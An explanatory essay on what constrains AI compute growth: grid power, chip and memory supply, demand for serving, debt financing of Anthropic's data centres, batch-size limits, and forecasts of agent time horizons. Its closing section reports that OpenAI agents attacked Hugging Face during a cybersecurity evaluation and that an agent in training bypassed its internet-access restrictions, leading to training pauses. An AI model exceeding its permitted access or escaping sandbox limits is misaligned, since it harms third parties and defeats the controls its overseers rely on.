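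China can build power stations faster than the United States, but it has fewer and worse AI chips and far less AI computing. Its abundant power hasn't made up for its scarce chips, which is what one would expect if the two are complements. The countries also differ in investment and trade restrictions, so the comparison can't show how much more AI computing the United States would build with China's grid.

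The evidence supports Epoch AI's view of the national total and CSIS's view of particular places. A company may wait years for a grid connection in Northern Virginia, but it may avoid that wait if it can choose its site and bring its own turbines. Regulators are also removing some obstacles. In 2024 two utilities were trying to stop Amazon from drawing 960 megawatts from a nuclear plant beside its data centre in Pennsylvania. According to Latitude Media, the federal energy regulator ordered PJM in December 2025 to change its rules so that data centres can set up at power plants, potentially without waiting for new transmission lines.

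### Chips and memory

An AI chip is a processor packaged together with stacks of fast memory. In its 2024 study, Epoch AI identified packaging and the supply of this memory as the main limits on chip production. It still expected factories to make enough chips by 2030 for one training run to use the equivalent of 100 million H100s.

Production seems to be on course for that. The world's stock of AI computing tripled in 2025, to about 20 million H100 equivalents. Even if it only doubled each year after that, it would reach 640 million by the end of 2030. 100 million would be 16 per cent of that total, within the 10 to 40 per cent that the study assumed one company could obtain.

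Yet chips can be scarce even when production grows fast, if demand grows faster. The hourly rent for an AI processor rose by about 30 per cent in the first months of 2026, although new chips normally make computing cheaper. Anthropic also agreed to rent all of one data centre and part of another from its competitor xAI, for up to $15 billion a year. Both facts show that working capacity is scarce. But the rent covers the chip, the building and the power together, so we can't tell from it which of them is in short supply.

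Memory makes up a growing share of the cost of a chip, and Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that it has reached nearly two thirds of the cost of components. The increase could mean that memory has become scarcer, or that designers put more of it in each chip. Memory often limits how fast a model can answer, so designers have good reason to add more.

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) works through an example with Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model whose trillion parameters take up 500 gigabytes. A rack of 72 Nvidia chips can read 576,000 gigabytes a second from memory, so reading the parameters once takes 0.87 milliseconds. The rack has to do this for every token it writes, but one reading serves all the users in a batch. For a request with 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens, a batch of B users takes

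- 869 + 0.5 × B milliseconds to move data
- 1.5 × B milliseconds to calculate

Since the rack can do both at once, the longer of the two determines the total time.

| Users in the batch | Moving data | Calculating | Output tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.92 seconds | 0.15 seconds | 109,000 |
| 869 | 1.30 seconds | 1.30 seconds | 667,000 |
| 2,000 | 1.87 seconds | 3.00 seconds | 667,000 |

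With 100 users, faster memory would help, but a processor that calculated twice as fast would make no difference. With 2,000 users, only faster calculation would help. In tests, chips reached 65 per cent of their rated calculating speed but only 30 per cent of their rated memory speed, so memory remains the bottleneck up to much larger batches than the table indicates.

### Better models or more users

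A shortage of computing capacity is easier to see in serving users than in training. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) describes usage limits and outages at Anthropic, whose server capacity had not kept up with demand. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?* explains that limits fall mainly on monthly subscriptions because a customer who uses a model ten times as much costs the provider roughly ten times as much but pays the same fee. Providers also save computing power by sending easy questions to smaller models.

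Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025, Nvidia's newest chips could have produced 20 billion output tokens a second from a model like Kimi K2.6 if each request had 8,000 input tokens. With 128,000 input tokens, which is common when an agent works on a large program, they could have produced 500 million. Demand at current prices might be 200 million to 4 billion tokens a second. It is growing about tenfold a year, while capacity is growing 3.4-fold.

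At those rates, the ratio of demand to capacity grows 2.9-fold each year. With the lowest estimate of demand and the highest of capacity, demand reaches capacity after a little more than four years. With the highest estimate of demand and the lowest of capacity, demand was already eight times capacity at the end of 2025. The tenfold figure also comes from counts that mix small and large models, and demand for large ones may be growing more slowly. The forecast of a shortage is therefore plausible, but its timing is very uncertain.

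Serving and training compete for many of the same chips, so a shortage in one can spread to the other. A provider can ease a serving shortage by using a smaller or more efficient model, or by raising prices so that some customers use less, but neither step produces a more capable model. Local power limits are more of a problem for training, because a large training run needs thousands of chips that exchange results constantly, while serving can be spread over many modest sites.

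The leading companies can still expand by taking a larger share of the world's AI compute. OpenAI and Anthropic together used perhaps 15 to 20 per cent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. If they started at 20 per cent and quadrupled their compute each year while the world tripled its own, their share would double to 40 per cent in about two and a half years and reach 80 per cent within five. After that, they could grow only as fast as the world produces chips and data centres.

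### Can companies borrow enough?

In November 2025, Anthropic announced a plan to invest $50 billion in computing infrastructure, when its annualized revenue was less than $9 billion. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced nearly $50 billion of debt raised for the plan. Investors committed $34.5 billion for TPU chips and lent $15.2 billion to build five data centres with 1.43 GW of capacity.

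Anthropic did not borrow this money itself. For the TPUs, a separate company borrows from investors, buys the equipment and leases it to Anthropic, whose payments service the debt. Broadcom, which profits when more TPUs are sold, has promised to cover part of the losses if Anthropic stops paying. The interest rates show how risky lenders think the deal is:

| Part of the TPU debt | Amount | Broadcom's support | Interest rate |
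|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | Yes | 1 percentage point above US government debt |
| A2 | $24 billion | Yes | 5.75% |
| B | $4.5 billion | No | 8.5% |

Lenders in the last group are also repaid last, so Broadcom's support lowers the interest rate by at most 2.75 percentage points, the difference between the second and third rows. If the whole $34.5 billion had paid 8.5 per cent instead of 5.75, the extra interest would have been about $0.95 billion a year, compared with Anthropic's annualized revenue of more than $47 billion by May 2026. Finance looks available at that price, and Epoch AI concludes that it is unlikely to be the immediate limit.

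The Information reports the opposite view, that capital has become the main bottleneck. The consulting firm McKinsey projects 156 GW for 2030, which could take almost $7 trillion in investment at up to $50 billion per gigawatt. The article introduces a panel of executives from Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda, which borrow heavily to rent out processors. The executives know the lending market well, but smaller firms may find credit much harder to get than Anthropic does.

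The Anthropic deals also depend on guarantors. Broadcom's exposure could reach $29 billion for slightly more than 1 GW. Broadcom and the lenders hope to finance over 20 GW through 2028 in a similar way, and guarantees on the same terms would exceed $500 billion. Investors would then rely on a few suppliers whose own income depends on the AI boom. The first deals succeeded during a period of extraordinary revenue growth, so they are limited evidence of how lenders would behave after a bad year.

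Money could become the limiting factor later, even if it isn't now. Total spending on AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year, nearly 1 per cent of world output. According to Epoch AI, once the leading companies have taken most of the existing capacity, this spending would have to more than double each year for their computing power to quadruple each year. That could happen only if AI made the whole economy grow much faster.

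### Delays that money cannot remove

With more processors, a company can train on more text at once, but it still has to do the training steps in order. Each step runs forwards and backwards through all the model's layers and updates the parameters that the next step needs. Larger batches reduce the number of steps, but beyond a point called the critical batch size, extra text in a batch improves the model less and less.

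Suppose a batch can usefully hold 100 million tokens, each step takes at least one second, and a run lasts 270 days. The run then has time for 23 million steps, or 2.3 × 10^15 tokens. At 20 tokens per parameter, the largest possible run uses about 1.6 × 10^30 FLOP. Doubling the number of processors would not raise this limit. Halving the minimum step time would allow twice as many tokens and a model twice as large, and so four times the compute. However, larger models usually have more layers, which makes each step longer.

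Epoch AI puts the real limit on a training run between 3 × 10^30 and 10^32 FLOP, at least 15 times the largest run it expected by 2030. If training compute kept growing fourfold a year, it would reach the lower figure around 2032. Engineers could raise the limit with faster connections between chips, different network layouts or methods that make larger batches useful, but funding that research doesn't guarantee it will succeed.

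Distance adds another delay when a company splits a run between sites. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes how each data centre could process part of a batch, then combine its results with the others' to update the model. Light takes about 20 milliseconds to travel 4,000 kilometres through optical fibre, which is short next to a one-second training step. Sending the results over a slow connection takes longer, because they include a number for every parameter. The 2024 study found that connections in line with existing trends would still allow runs of at least 3 × 10^29 FLOP.

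### What slower growth would do

If any of these limits slows the growth of compute, capabilities may also improve more slowly. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimate the effect on METR's time horizons, the length of task that an agent can complete with a given reliability. Their model has two equations:

Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

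Y is the time horizon, C is training compute, and A is the efficiency of algorithms, so A × C is effective compute. The equation for A has the same form as Whitfill and Wu's, with the compute used for experiments, E, as the research input. The higher β is, the harder new ideas become to find.

The second equation implies that A grows in proportion to A^(−β) × E^λ. For that rate to stay constant, the fall in the first term must cancel the rise in the second, so A has to grow λ/β times as fast as E. If training and experiments take constant shares of total compute, then

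growth of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of compute

where γ is the elasticity of the time horizon with respect to effective compute. Whitfill and colleagues infer that γ is constant, because both compute and time horizons grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025. Halving the growth of compute would then halve the growth of time horizons. If they had been doubling every 7 months, they would double every 14.

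The forecast uses OpenAI's projections of its spending, under which the growth of its compute slows from about 2028. Agents would then reach a one-month horizon at 50 per cent reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80 per cent reliability, the delay would be seven years. More demanding milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them would come after the slowdown.

The model assumes that compute for experiments is the only input limiting algorithmic research. This is an extreme position in the dispute over whether labour can replace compute, and it rules out a software intelligence explosion by assumption. An appendix adds researchers' labour as a second input. Suppose λ/β is 1, labour and experiments have equal weight, and both inputs had been growing at the same rate. If compute's growth rate then halved while labour's stayed the same, time horizons would still grow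 at 62.5 per cent of their former rate.

Whitfill and colleagues tested part of the model on two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in compute but use the same algorithms. The logarithm of the time horizon rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute, and a single slope accounted for 91 per cent of the variation after they allowed for different starting levels. The line flattened slightly at the highest levels of compute, and most of the time horizons were estimated from other benchmarks. The result supports a constant γ, but the test can't show that algorithms improve only as fast as compute for experiments grows.

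Recent data also fit the assumption of steady growth less well. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* estimates that time horizons have doubled every 89 days since 2024, much faster than the seven months the paper relied on. OpenAI's computing capacity grew about fourfold in 2024 and again in 2025, so the acceleration doesn't seem to come from faster growth in compute. If other improvements can make time horizons grow faster while compute grows steadily, they might also reduce the effect of a slowdown in compute growth.

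### Training held back for safety

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training although they had the processors to continue. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. *Path to Astra* (2026) describes how OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning intended to prepare its latest models for release. The pause, announced in August, lasted two weeks, and OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks, according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

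In September, an OpenAI agent in training got past restrictions on its internet access. The company said it would pause other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

A lack of confidence in the safeguards held up these runs, and more chips or electricity would not have restarted them any sooner. The companies could in principle use the free processors for other work, which would make the loss smaller than the length of the pauses suggests. Still, if the training runs of 2026 fall short of a forecast based on power and chips, part of the shortfall may come from those weeks rather than from scarcity.
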